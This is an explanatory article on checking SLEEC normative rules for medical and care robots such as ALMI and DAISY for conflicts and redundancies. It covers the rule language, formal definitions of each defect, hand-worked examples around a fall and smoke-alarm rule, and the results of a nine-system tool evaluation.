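# Automated Conflict Detection in Normative Requirements for Autonomous Medical Systems

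## How stakeholder values become rules a computer can check

Automated conflict detection is a software engineering technique for finding contradictions among an autonomous system's normative requirements, the rules that limit its behaviour for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC) reasons. Stakeholders, meaning anyone with a say or an interest in the system, from patients and carers to lawyers and engineers, write these rules in a restricted formal language. A program then searches for situations in which no system could obey them all. The search needs only the rules, so it can run before the system is built.

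Such contradictions can arise between obligations that are each reasonable. For example, a care robot finds its user lying on the kitchen floor at home and asks whether it should call for help, and the user refuses. Duty of care, the obligation to protect a person in one's charge from harm, requires the call, but respect for consent forbids it. No single action satisfies both. Calling also affects privacy, because a support worker who answers by video will see inside the home and may see the user half-dressed. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, take their definition of a normative conflict from the philosopher John Horty, who describes it as a case where two actions ought both to happen but nobody can perform both. Their example is a user who risks harm by refusing medicine or refusing to get dressed. A robot's makers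 have to decide in advance and in writing how to handle conflicts that a human carer would weigh on the spot.

The approach comes mainly from the University of York and the University of Toronto. Townsend and colleagues, at York, published a method for deriving the rules in 2022, and York researchers published a first tool for checking them in 2023. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), from York, Toronto, Smith College and the University of Brasilia, widened the range of checks and applied them to nine systems in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), at York, set out the full rule language in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. In March 2026, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues combined the parts into a single process in *Social, Legal,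 Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. Many of the same researchers worked on most of these papers, so much of the evidence about the approach comes from the people who developed it.

### Four medical systems

Four of the systems that the York and Toronto groups have studied belong to medicine or care.

ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) is a TIAGo, a one-armed mobile robot from PAL Robotics, that helps a person with mild motor and cognitive impairments prepare a meal. According to the University of Toronto's collection of case studies, it gives step-by-step spoken instructions, fetches ingredients and utensils, and reminds the user where to find items it cannot reach.

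The assistive-dressing robot dresses people who need help and monitors their well-being while it works. The version that Townsend and colleagues describe has cameras and voice recognition, controls the curtains, connects to a remote support team, and receives data from a smart watch that detects falls.

The Body Sensor Network monitors a patient's health continuously in order to detect emergencies. Feng and colleagues list it as a prototype.

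DAISY, short for Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted A&E Triage (*LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025), directs patients through triage in a hospital emergency department, known in Britain as accident and emergency (A&E). Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care.

Feng and colleagues class the dressing robot and DAISY as prototypes too. They mark only ALMI as "deployed", which probably means that the software ran on a real robot under test conditions. The University of York calls the same machine a "proof-of-concept robotic assistant" on its project page, *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)*. The Toronto entry, *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, lists "simulation" and "modelling" beside "deployed". An early planning study, *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (2022), used a simulated user and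 robot. In the latest account, *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (2026), Stefanakos, a York researcher on the project, reports simulations and trials with a physical TIAGo in a home-like setting, where it moved between rooms, retrieved objects and replanned its route around a person. Evidence about any of the four systems therefore concerns a system that has not yet entered routine care.

### From principles to rules

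Because principles such as dignity or autonomy are too abstract for a machine to follow, Townsend and colleagues turn them into rules through a guided discussion among stakeholders. They use the dressing robot as a worked example.

The discussion begins with a list of principles that matter in the setting. Its core is the seven duties of the moral philosopher W. D. Ross (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice), supplemented by principles from bioethics, legislation, professional codes, religious custom and the testimony of community members. The list is deliberately unranked, on the view that a principle's weight depends on where people apply it. For the dressing robot, the list includes beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and privacy. One value can yield quite different instructions under the five SLEEC headings. Dignity, for example,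 can mean addressing the user by a preferred title (social), keeping personal information confidential (legal), letting people make their own tea if they want to (ethical), leaving doors open so that the user can move about (empathetic) and helping with religious dress (cultural).

No sensor measures autonomy, so the participants next look for a proxy, a concrete stand-in for the principle. They use the user's assent, since the robot can register whether the user agrees, and also the user's instructions. Privacy splits into visual privacy, which is at stake when the user is undressed, and informational privacy, which concerns personal data. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules written this way capture only certain features of a principle.

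A proxy is useful only if the machine can do something about it, so the stakeholders ask the roboticists what the hardware and software can do, and link proxies to capabilities. They link voice recognition to assent and to instructions. They link speech synthesis to psychological well-being, because the robot can reassure the user. They link voice-only calls to the support team to both well-being and visual privacy, since the user may be undressed when the robot needs help. The exercise also reveals side effects of design choices. For example, using a camera to detect motion has many implications for privacy, while using an infrared sensor has few.

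The links can also reveal a missing capability. Calinescu and colleagues write that familiarity with the ethical and legal frameworks led the ALMI team to add a way to check whether a fallen user assents to a call for support. Without that function, a robot could detect the fall and place the call, but a rule about refusal would have no effect on it.

The participants use the links to write preliminary rules. For example, the dressing robot respects autonomy by opening the curtains when the user asks. The stakeholders then look for values that this rule could damage and identify privacy, because the user may be undressed. They judge which principle matters more in this setting (Townsend and colleagues call this salience) and add an exception to the rule. The robot now opens the curtains unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why. Such an "unless" clause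 is called a defeater because it cancels or replaces the rule's original response.

The participants then record how the amended rule affects each principle. The exception improves privacy and explainability at some cost to autonomy and psychological health. Because a person whose robot disobeys may become upset, the participants add another defeater, which has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. This improves autonomy and psychological health but reduces privacy. To recognise distress, the robot may need software that detects emotions, and Townsend and colleagues point out that using such software may create a legal duty to inform the user, which would require another rule.

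Townsend and colleagues would stop refining a rule once further refinement no longer increases anyone's confidence in it. They do not claim that a group can ever find all the exceptions, and they describe the method as a proof of concept. Its main strength is that it leaves a record, so a reader of the curtain rule can see which values the group traded off and why. The worked example cannot establish whether another group would make the same trade-off, and a panel that put privacy above distress would have produced an equally clear rule with the opposite result.

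### How the rule language works

Getir Yaman and colleagues developed the language for these rules together with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. These partners strongly preferred its wording to the "if-then-else" style of ordinary programming, mainly because rules with several exceptions were easier to read. A SLEEC rule has the pattern "when trigger then response unless exception". Calinescu and colleagues give this one for ALMI:

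```
R1  when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
    unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

*MealTime* is an event, something that happens at an instant and that the system can notice or do. A timer in the system issues it. *InformUser* and *RemindLater* are also events, but the robot performs them. *userOccupied* is a measure, a value that the robot can read whenever it needs to. It is true when the user is busy with something personal that the robot should not interrupt. Measures can also be numbers, such as a temperature, or ordered scales, such as light, moderate and strong. By convention, event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one. Every event and measure must appear in a list of definitions before the rules, so rule writers can refer only to things that the system can perceive or do.

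The phrase *within 10 minutes* sets a deadline. The *unless* clause is the defeater. If the user is busy, the duty to postpone the reminder replaces the duty to announce the meal. A defeater may also have no response of its own, in which case the rule does not apply when the defeater is true.

Software cannot search for contradictions in English, so it translates each rule into logic. In the translation that Feng and colleagues use, defeaters disappear and become ordinary conditions. The main part of R1 then amounts to this:

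∀*t* [ MealTime(*t*) ∧ ¬userOccupied(*t*) → ∃*t′* ( *t* ≤ *t′* ≤ *t* + 10 ∧ InformUser(*t′*) ) ]

The formula means that for every time *t* at which a meal falls due while the user is not occupied, the robot informs the user at some time *t′* at most ten minutes later. A computer can test this formula against a trace, which is a timed record of events and measures in one possible run of the system. If *MealTime* occurs at minute 0 with *userOccupied* false, a trace with *InformUser* at minute 7 obeys R1, but a trace in which *InformUser* first occurs at minute 12 breaks it. Most checks on a set of rules are questions about the traces that obey every rule.

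The translation also makes explicit some details that the English version leaves vague. Under this reading, the system checks *userOccupied* when the meal falls due. If the telephone rings three minutes later, the robot must still announce the meal, and it has to interrupt the call if the call lasts past the deadline. R1 by itself also does not guarantee that a busy user ever hears about the meal. A robot that issues *RemindLater* and never mentions food again has complied with R1, but a user with a cognitive impairment could then miss dinner, so another rule would have to require a follow-up reminder.

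An *otherwise* clause specifies what must happen if the right response does not occur in time, whereas an *unless* clause covers circumstances in which the normal response would be wrong. R1 has no *otherwise* clause, but its writers could add *otherwise AlertCarer* (an invented event) after *within 10 minutes*, so that a carer would receive a message if the loudspeaker were broken. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm within two seconds when its camera starts near a person, and must fly home if it cannot.

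Rules can require or forbid events, and a prohibition always needs a time limit, because without one it would disable the event permanently. ALMI's rule for falls, R3, uses both forms. It requires a call for help with *when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes*, and its defeater adds *unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes*. When the person on the kitchen floor refuses help, the measure humanAssents is false, and the defeater implements respect for autonomy by forbidding the call for four minutes.

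Where a rule has several defeaters, the last one whose condition holds decides the outcome. Written this way, the curtain rule keeps the curtains closed when the user is undressed and calm, and opens them when the user is undressed and highly distressed. The number of these exceptions varies widely between systems. Feng and colleagues count 4 defeaters in the Body Sensor Network's 29 rules, 8 in ALMI's 39, and 20 in DAISY's 26. The dressing robot has 39 defeaters in 31 rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues warn that rules with many exceptions and deadlines can interact in unexpected ways, which is the main reason for automating the search for conflicts.

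### From rules to a running system

Deriving rules is one part of a longer process that Calinescu and colleagues divide into five stages:

1. Engineers specify what the system can perceive and do.
2. Stakeholders derive the rules. The whole method of Townsend and colleagues fits here.
3. Software checks the rules for well-formedness issues, which are logical defects such as conflicts and redundancies, and the stakeholders repair what it finds.
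4. Engineers build the rules into the system, through the data that train it and through guardrails, software that constrains its actions while it runs.
5. Engineers verify that the system complies.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If revision can't fix the problem, the team cancels the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good outcome because it prevents the use of a system that could violate people's norms. For ALMI, the process could start from the tasks that the project had defined with potential users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona.

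The third stage finds two faults in the fall rule, R3. One is a conflict with R2, which requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls and refuses help at minute 0, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. R2 requires a call by minute 3, but R3 forbids one until minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which would leave the robot a minute to call even if the alarm sounded at the same moment as the fall.

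The other fault in R3 is more alarming. An unconscious person cannot assent, so *humanAssents* is false, and R3 forbids the robot from calling for help when the user needs it most. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and withholds assent. This requires a new measure, *userResponsive*, and a new capability to determine its value. For example, the robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to detect an answer.

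These repairs improve the rules, but a patient's trust in the finished robot depends on a chain of four links, and the fall rule can fail at any of them.

| Link | How the fall rule could fail there | Evidence that tests the link |
|---|---|---|
| Values to rules | Stakeholders treat a spoken refusal as all there is to autonomy | Philosophical argument; legal texts |
| Rules to a consistent set | A smoke alarm requires the call that a refusal forbids | Proofs; tool evaluations; studies of people repairing rules |
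| Consistent set to design | The robot finishes fetching ingredients before it reacts to the fall | Proofs of conformance, a match between a model of the system and a rule |
| Design to running system | The speech recogniser takes a mumbled "no" for a "yes" | Tests on robots; records of guardrails in operation |

Each kind of evidence tests a different link, so success on one test does not establish the others. For example, a proof that the repaired rules contain no conflict does not show that the microphone works. Nor can a flawless demonstration in a test kitchen show that the stakeholders chose the right rules.

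Changes at one stage can also cause problems at another. Cutting the ban on emergency calls from four minutes to one removes the contradiction with the smoke alarm, but it also means that a conscious adult who has clearly refused help is protected from an unwanted call for only one minute. Whether that still respects the person's autonomy is a question about values, outside the scope of a consistency check. Errors can also enter when rules are turned into a design. Calinescu and colleagues write that the guardrail for the repaired fall rule blocks the emergency call unless the user assents or a higher-priority event, such as a smoke alarm, intervenes. This description omits the condition about responsiveness that they had added one stage earlier. It is only an informal summary, but if an engineer built the guardrail from it, the robot would again fail to call for help when a person is unconscious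 on the floor.

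## What the proofs establish about conflicting rules

Software can sometimes prove mathematically whether a set of rules is consistent. Unlike a test, which covers only the runs somebody tried, a proof covers every possible run. But what a proof tells us about conflicts depends on its definition of "conflict", and the two main checking methods use different definitions.

### Traces and permitted behaviour

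Feng and colleagues define a trace as a finite list of states:

σ = (*E*₁, *M*₁, δ₁), (*E*₂, *M*₂, δ₂), …, (*E*ₙ, *M*ₙ, δₙ)

Each state records the set of events *E* that happen at one moment, the value *M* of every measure at that moment, and the time δ. Time increases from each state to the next. Because *E* is a set, several events can happen at the same moment.

Their running example is a simpler version of the dressing robot's curtain rule:

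```
C1  when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
    unless underDressed
```

When a user asks and the robot does nothing, the trace satisfies C1 if the user is undressed, because the exception applies, but violates it if the user is dressed.

For a set of rules *S*, the permitted behaviour *L*(*S*) is the set of all traces that obey every rule in *S*. Adding a rule can shrink *L*(*S*) but never enlarge it.

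*L*(*S*) always contains at least one trace, so checking that it is non-empty does not test whether the rules are consistent. Every rule begins with "when", so a trace in which no trigger occurs obeys any set of rules, however contradictory. For example, a care robot cannot break a rule if its user never falls and never asks for anything. A useful definition of consistency therefore has to be based on traces in which triggers occur.

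### Five kinds of defect

The simplest defect is a vacuous conflict, in which a rule's trigger can never occur without some rule being broken. Feng and colleagues pair C1 with a rule that forbids opening the curtains for 40 minutes after any request. When a dressed user asks, C1 requires the robot to open them within 30 minutes, and the ban outlasts that deadline. No permitted trace contains a request from a dressed user. In symbols, rule *r* is in vacuous conflict if

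*L*(*S*) ∩ *L*(trigger of *r*) = ∅

where *L*(trigger of *r*) is the set of traces in which *r*'s trigger occurs and its conditions hold.

A situational conflict needs a particular history. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of a call to support, and another forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after a request from a dressed user. Either trigger can occur harmlessly on its own. But if the robot calls support at minute 1, leaves the curtains closed, and receives a request at minute 11, it must open them by minute 41 and may not open them until after minute 41. Nobody has broken a rule by minute 11, yet every continuation breaks one. Rule *r* is in situational conflict if

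∃*h* : *h* ends with the trigger of *r*, *h* has broken no rule so far, and no continuation of *h* belongs to *L*(*S*)

Here *h* is a history, the part of a trace up to the trigger. In the full definition, a situation can also fix some future values of measures, such as whether the user will still be undressed ten minutes later. In a vacuous conflict, the extreme case, every history that ends with the trigger is a dead end.

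Redundancy is less dangerous. A rule is redundant if removing it permits nothing new:

*L*(*S* ∖ {*r*}) ⊆ *L*(*S*)

Suppose one rule requires the robot to signal at once when a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. Together these rules guarantee what C1 requires, so C1 is redundant. If the second rule allowed 40 minutes, C1 would no longer be redundant.

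The other two defects concern what the rules are for, so stakeholders must supply more than the rules. They write a "fact", a statement that something occurs. For instance, a stakeholder who wants the robot to stay with a patient after a fall could write *exists UserFallen while not LeaveUser within 30 minutes*. Rules are over-restrictive for a wanted behaviour *p* if no permitted trace contains it:

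*L*(*S*) ∩ *L*(*p*) = ∅

In an example from Feng and colleagues, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It will therefore have left by minute 25 at the latest, so it cannot stay for 30 minutes. The two rules cause a problem only once someone specifies that the robot should stay that long.

Rules are insufficient against an unwanted behaviour *c* if some permitted trace contains it:

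*L*(*S*) ∩ *L*(*c*) ≠ ∅

This is the same calculation, but the opposite answer is the bad one. Nothing in the logic distinguishes a purpose from a harm, so people have to label them. Feng and colleagues treat the same situation, a dressed user asking for open curtains, as a privacy concern in one example and as desirable behaviour in another.

A clearer privacy concern would be the robot opening the curtains when an undressed user asks it to. C1 does not prevent this, because its exception removes the duty to open the curtains without forbidding the robot to open them. Many readers would take "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" to mean that the curtains stay closed when the user is undressed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that the sentence only suggests this. They compare it to "Ana attends the meeting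 unless she is in Rome". A speaker can add without contradiction that Ana may still attend remotely from Rome, so the sentence does not mean that she will be absent if she is there. Following the logician W. V. Quine, they define "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, which leaves φ open when ψ is true. A stakeholder who wants a prohibition has to write one, as the makers of ALMI's fall rule did.

### Checking the whole set at once

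Feng and colleagues turn each of these definitions into a satisfiability question. Their program translates the rules into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". Each occurrence of an event and each reading of the measures becomes an object with a time attached. One extra formula ensures that two readings taken at the same moment agree. A solver called LEGOS then searches for objects and times that make all the formulas true.

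| Defect | What the solver looks for | Answer that reveals the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict of *r* | A trace that obeys all the rules and contains *r*'s trigger | None exists |
| Redundancy of *r* | A trace that obeys all the other rules and breaks *r* | None exists |
| Over-restrictiveness for *p* | A trace that obeys all the rules and contains *p* | None exists |
| Insufficiency against *c* | A trace that obeys all the rules and contains *c* | One exists |
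| Situational conflict of *r* | A history in which *r*'s trigger occurs while other duties block its response | One exists |

When no trace exists, the solver gives a proof. For C1 and the 40-minute ban, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a dressed user asks for open curtains at some time *a*.
2. By C1, the robot opens the curtains at some time *b*, where *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *a* + 30.
3. By the ban, the robot does not open the curtains at any time from *a* to *a* + 40.
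4. Time *b* lies inside that interval, which is a contradiction.

Since *a* can be any time, the proof's four steps rule out infinitely many traces. The program also records which parts of the rules the proof used and highlights them for the stakeholders. Here both deadlines matter, because the contradiction would disappear if the ban lasted only 20 minutes.

When a trace exists, the solver produces it as an example. A stakeholder worried about privacy would see a short trace in which the robot opens the curtains at the user's request while the measure *underDressed* is true.

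Situational conflicts are harder to detect because the definition requires that some history exists and that every continuation of it fails. The program instead searches for a recognisable cause of failure. A duty is forced if the robot has no permitted alternative to it, and blocked if a forced duty rules it out. In the curtain example, the duty to open the curtains by minute 41 blocks the prohibition that the request triggers at minute 11. If a rule is triggered while its whole response is blocked, a violation is inevitable.

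### Checking rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate rules into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that run side by side and synchronise on shared events. The event *tock* marks the passage of one unit of time, which is a second in their tool. Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger, monitors the response, and starts again.

To compare two rules, the tool runs their processes in parallel, so that an event both rules mention can happen only when both allow it. The FDR model checker then explores the states the combination can reach. The rules conflict if the combination can reach a state where nothing more can happen, or where time can pass but no other event can ever occur. The tool skips pairs of rules that have no events in common.

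One example is a firefighting drone. It must fly home within a minute if its battery becomes critical while the air is below 25°C, but it must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. FDR returned a history in which the battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and the model stops 47 seconds after that, when the first rule requires the drone to fly home and the second forbids it.

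The two methods can disagree about whether rules conflict. In another drone example, when the battery is critical and a person is nearby, one rule requires the drone to fly home and another requires it to sound an alarm. FDR reports a conflict because each rule's process blocks the other's event while it waits for its own. Under the definitions of Feng and colleagues, both events can happen at the same moment, so the drone can obey both rules. Because their tool and the York tool check for different things, they decline to compare how many issues each detects. A reader told that a medical rule set is "conflict-free" therefore needs to know which method produced that result.

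Troquard and colleagues offer a simpler translation into propositional logic, which has no quantifiers and no clock. They split a rule's vocabulary into conditions that the robot senses and obligations that it acquires. For the full curtain rule, including the exception for distress, they use *a* for a request, *d* for a dressed user and *h* for a highly distressed one. The obligations are *o* (open the curtains), *n* (do not open them) and *s* (explain why):

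(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

A robot could feed its current observations into this formula and derive its obligations with ordinary software. But the logic treats *o* and *n* as unrelated symbols, so a duty to open the curtains and a duty not to open them don't contradict each other until somebody adds a formula that makes the two mutually exclusive. The translation also has no clock, so it cannot distinguish a four-minute ban from a one-minute ban. The published repair of ALMI's smoke-alarm conflict consists only of that change in duration.

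### What a pairwise check misses

Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most agents to need tens of rules rather than hundreds, and comparing two rules at a time keeps each search small. But some defects involve three rules, and some only one.

Consider three invented rules for a care robot:

```
V1  when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
V2  when CallEmergencySupport then StartVideo within 1 minute
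V3  when HumanOnFloor then not StartVideo within 10 minutes
```

After a fall, a robot can obey any two of the rules V1, V2 and V3. It can call and start the video (V1 and V2), call without video (V1 and V3), or not call at all (V2 and V3). It cannot obey all three, because it must call by minute 4 and start the video by minute 5, but must not start the video until after minute 10. The fall rule V1 is in vacuous conflict in the full set but not in any pair.

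In a pairwise check, FDR would report a conflict between V2 and V3, since a robot that calls for help during the video ban gets stuck. This conflict would seem minor because the robot could avoid it by not calling. Only V1 removes that option, and V1 is not part of the pair. The stakeholders would therefore learn that two rules can clash, but not that every fall ends in a violation.

Comparing rules two at a time can miss redundancy. In the example above, C1 is redundant because two other rules together imply it, but neither implies it alone.

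A rule can also conflict with itself. For example, ALMI's repaired fall rule requires a call within four minutes of a fall but forbids one for a minute if the user is responsive and refuses. Suppose the robot finds the user unresponsive at minute 0 and has not called by minute 3.5. The user then becomes responsive, the fall detector again reports a person on the floor, and the user refuses help. The rule now requires a call by minute 4 because of the first report and forbids one until minute 4.5 because of the second. This is a situational conflict under Feng and colleagues' definition, because every occurrence of a trigger creates its own duty.

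The pairwise method excludes this history in two ways. Its process for a rule does not accept a new trigger until it has finished the previous one. Its conflict check also fixes each measure at the value first read, so that both rules work from the same information. The model does not cover a user who cannot respond at first and refuses later, or who changes their mind. This is a serious omission for a rule about consent, since patients are entitled to change their minds.

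### The fall and the smoke alarm, worked by hand

The conflict between ALMI's fall rule, R3, and its smoke-alarm rule, R2, is small enough to solve completely. R2 requires a call within two minutes of an alarm. R3 forbids calls for a period after a fallen user refuses help. Calinescu and colleagues give that period as four minutes in their table of rules but three in their explanation of the conflict. The calculation below covers both values and was done by hand from the published definitions, not by either tool.

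Let the alarm sound at minute 0, so that the robot must call between minute 0 and minute 2. Let the user refuse at minute *f*, which is negative if the refusal comes before the alarm, and let the ban last *b* minutes. The ban runs from *f* to *f* + *b*. Assume that the robot has not already called in response to the alarm. It then has no permitted moment to call if the ban begins by minute 2 and lasts at least until minute 2:

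*f* ≤ 2 and *f* + *b* ≥ 2, or equivalently 2 − *b* ≤ *f* ≤ 2

| Length of ban | Refusals that leave no permitted moment to call |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes (table of rules) | From 2 minutes before the alarm to 2 minutes after it |
| 3 minutes (explanation) | From 1 minute before the alarm to 2 minutes after it |
| 1 minute (repaired rule) | From 1 minute after the alarm to 2 minutes after it |

Refusals before the alarm are worse because they can make breaking a rule unavoidable. If the user refuses one minute before the alarm and the resulting ban on calling lasts four minutes, the ban is already in force when the alarm sounds and outlasts the deadline for calling. The robot must then break one of the two rules. If the user refuses after the alarm, a robot that called as soon as it heard the alarm has already done its duty.

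The one-minute ban removes all clashes of the worse kind. Any ban shorter than two minutes would do the same, because it would end before the deadline even if the alarm and the refusal coincided.

The repaired rules can still conflict. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, the robot has not yet called, and the user falls and refuses at minute 1.5. The call is due by minute 2, but the new ban lasts until minute 2.5, so the robot cannot obey both rules. The repaired pair is therefore still in situational conflict as Feng and colleagues define it. It also conflicts under the definition that Getir Yaman and colleagues use, because the two processes can reach a state where the robot cannot call and time cannot pass.

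Shortening the ban further would not help, because a ban of any length leaves no time to call if the refusal comes just before the deadline. The rules need a priority as well as a shorter ban. One option is to add an exception to the end of R3, *unless smokeAlarmActive* (an invented measure), so that a refusal after the alarm imposes no ban. As described, ALMI's guardrail already lets a smoke alarm override a refusal. The repaired rule does not, so a verifier who checked the robot against the written rule would be checking something different from what the guardrail does.

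The conflict also depends on R3's explicit prohibition. If its exception were simply *unless (not humanAssents)*, a refusal would cancel the duty to call and leave the robot free to call anyway. R3 could then never conflict with R2, but it would not protect a user who refuses.

### Whether any robot could comply

The remaining conflict in the repaired pair is avoidable, because the robot walked into it by waiting a minute and a half. This suggests a more practical question than whether the rules can ever clash: could some robot obey them all, whatever happens around it? Computer scientists call this realisability. In symbols:

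∃ controller ∀ environment : the resulting trace belongs to *L*(*S*)

The controller determines when the robot calls for help, while the environment controls when smoke alarms sound, when people fall and whether they refuse. The controller has to select its actions without information about future events.

Neither definition of conflict determines whether the rules are realisable, meaning that the robot can follow them whatever its environment does. A situational conflict can depend on the robot having acted foolishly earlier, so finding one does not prove that the rules are unrealisable. The check for vacuous conflict looks for one permitted trace in which the trigger occurs. That trace can depend on a cooperative environment, so passing the check does not prove that the rules are realisable. R2, for example, passes if there is a permitted trace in which a smoke alarm sounds and nobody falls.

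Whether R2 and the repaired R3 are realisable depends on how often the fall detector reports, which neither rule mentions. Each *HumanOnFloor* event with a refusal starts a new one-minute ban. If such refusals are always more than a minute apart, a sufficiently fast robot can always comply by calling as soon as the alarm sounds or, if a ban is in force, in the gap after that ban ends. The gap comes at most a minute after the alarm, which is within the deadline.

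Now suppose the detector reports the same person every 30 seconds for as long as they lie on the floor, and the person keeps refusing. Each ban begins before the previous one ends. If a smoke alarm sounds at minute 3 while this continues, R2 requires the robot to call by minute 5, but R3 forbids calling throughout that time. No controller can obey both rules in this environment, so the repaired pair is unrealisable unless somebody guarantees that refusals will not arrive so close together.

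This too is a hand calculation. An engineer who knew about the problem could easily remove it, for example by having the detector issue one event per fall. But a consistency check that treats every possible continuation as available to the robot will not supply the missing assumption about the sensor.

### The unresponsive patient

The other fault that Calinescu and colleagues find in the fall rule, its ban on calling for an unconscious person, is an over-restriction. To obtain this result from the definition, stakeholders have to state the behaviour they want, which they could write as:

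```
exists HumanOnFloor and (not humanAssents)
while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

R3 forbids exactly this, so no permitted trace contains it and the rules are over-restrictive. This result depends on the deadline in the fact. Calinescu and colleagues write that no feasible trace has the robot calling emergency services for an unresponsive person, but R3's ban expires after four minutes, so a robot that called at minute 5 would break no rule. If the stakeholders had asked only for a call within ten minutes, the check would have found such a trace and reported no problem, even though the robot would have had no duty to call and the patient could have been left without help.

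The fact "not humanAssents" is also ambiguous. With only the original measures, it describes both an unconscious patient, for whom the call is a purpose of the system, and a conscious patient who has said no, for whom the same call is a harm. No rule written with those measures can treat the two patients differently, so the repair needs the measure *userResponsive*.

Adding the measure alone could hide the fault. Suppose the stakeholders define *userResponsive*, leave R3 unchanged, and ask whether the robot can ever call within four minutes for an unresponsive person. The solver can choose any combination of values for the measures, so it can produce a trace in which the person is unresponsive and *humanAssents* is true. In that trace R3 requires the call, and the check passes. An unconscious person cannot assent, but the solver excludes such traces only if someone adds that fact to the specification.

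Even a correct pass on the over-restrictiveness check shows only that the robot may make the call in at least one permitted run. To show that it must, stakeholders need the matching insufficiency check, which looks for a permitted run where a person is unresponsive on the floor and the robot makes no call within four minutes. The repaired rule passes this check as well. Its exception applies only to responsive users, so the duty to call still applies for anyone else, and no permitted run contains the harm.

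### Limits of the theorems

A checking method is sound if every problem it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real problem. Feng and colleagues prove that a trace satisfying the rules and facts exists if and only if their logical translation has a solution, so their checks for vacuous conflict and redundancy are sound and complete. The theorem also covers over-restrictiveness and insufficiency, but only for the purposes and harms that stakeholders have written down.

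For situational conflicts, the theorem establishes that a conflict is real if the solver finds a history in which a rule's response is blocked at the moment of its trigger, but a conflict may still exist if the solver finds no such history. Feng and colleagues call the missed cases transitive conflicts and leave them to future work. In these cases, nothing blocks the response when the trigger occurs, but duties that arise later make a violation unavoidable.

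The three video rules show how this happens. At the moment of the fall, nothing prevents the robot from calling for help, so the response to V1 is not blocked. The conflict arises only when the robot calls, because V2 then requires a video that V3 forbids. The tool can still find this conflict, since its check for vacuous conflict would report V1 and its situational check would report V2 in the situation after the call. But no theorem guarantees that the tool will catch every transitive conflict in one of these ways.

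Feng and colleagues write that when their tool finds no issues, it produces a proof of correctness, meaning the absence of well-formedness issues. Under their theorems, such a proof can cover vacuous conflicts, redundancy, and the named purposes and harms, but it cannot cover situational conflicts in general, which are the kind that ALMI's smoke alarm produces.

The pairwise method has different gaps. FDR can explore only finitely many states, so a numerical measure such as room temperature must have a limited range, such as whole numbers from 0 to 35, while the first-order method has no such restriction. FDR can search every reachable state in its model of two rules and unchanging measures, including states that lead to a clash through a chain of later events. A team could reasonably use both methods, as Calinescu and colleagues recommend, but even if neither finds a conflict, there could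 still be conflicts that neither model represents.

The theorems also don't guarantee that the programs applying them are correct. Feng and colleagues' theorems concern a translation defined on paper, and for situational conflicts they give a proof sketch rather than a full proof. Getir Yaman and colleagues implemented their translation in about 700 lines of code that closely follow the mathematical definitions, and they tested every construct in the rule language. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but it isn't a proof, and a programming error could still produce a false verdict.

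## What the tools found in medical rule sets

Feng and colleagues built their checks into a program called LEGOS-SLEEC and ran it on 233 rules for nine systems. Four of the systems are for care and health, and they account for 125 of the rules. The other five include a forest-protection agent, a factory robot and a driver-attention monitor.

### The nine-case evaluation

Eight stakeholders wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in teams of two to five per system. Each team reviewed its rules by hand and agreed on them, then met the tool's developers for one session and judged whether each issue the tool had reported was relevant or spurious.

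All eight stakeholders were also co-authors of the paper. Throughout the project, Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the authors who developed the method, so nobody could write rules to suit the program. But the people who judged the tool's reports still had an interest in the result.

This is what the program reported for the four medical systems:

| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Insufficiencies | Spurious reports | Run time |
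|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 seconds |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.3 seconds |
| Body Sensor Network | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 46 seconds |
| DAISY | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 30.4 seconds |
| All four | 125 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 | |

The program found no vacuous conflicts or over-restrictiveness in these four systems. Feng and colleagues think the hand review had probably removed any vacuous conflicts.

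The abstract gives a total of 62 issues for all nine systems, but the results table adds up to 68 confirmed issues, and a later table about repairs covers only 63. Compared with the results table, the repair table has four fewer issues for an autonomous car and one fewer for the dressing robot, which goes from two to one.

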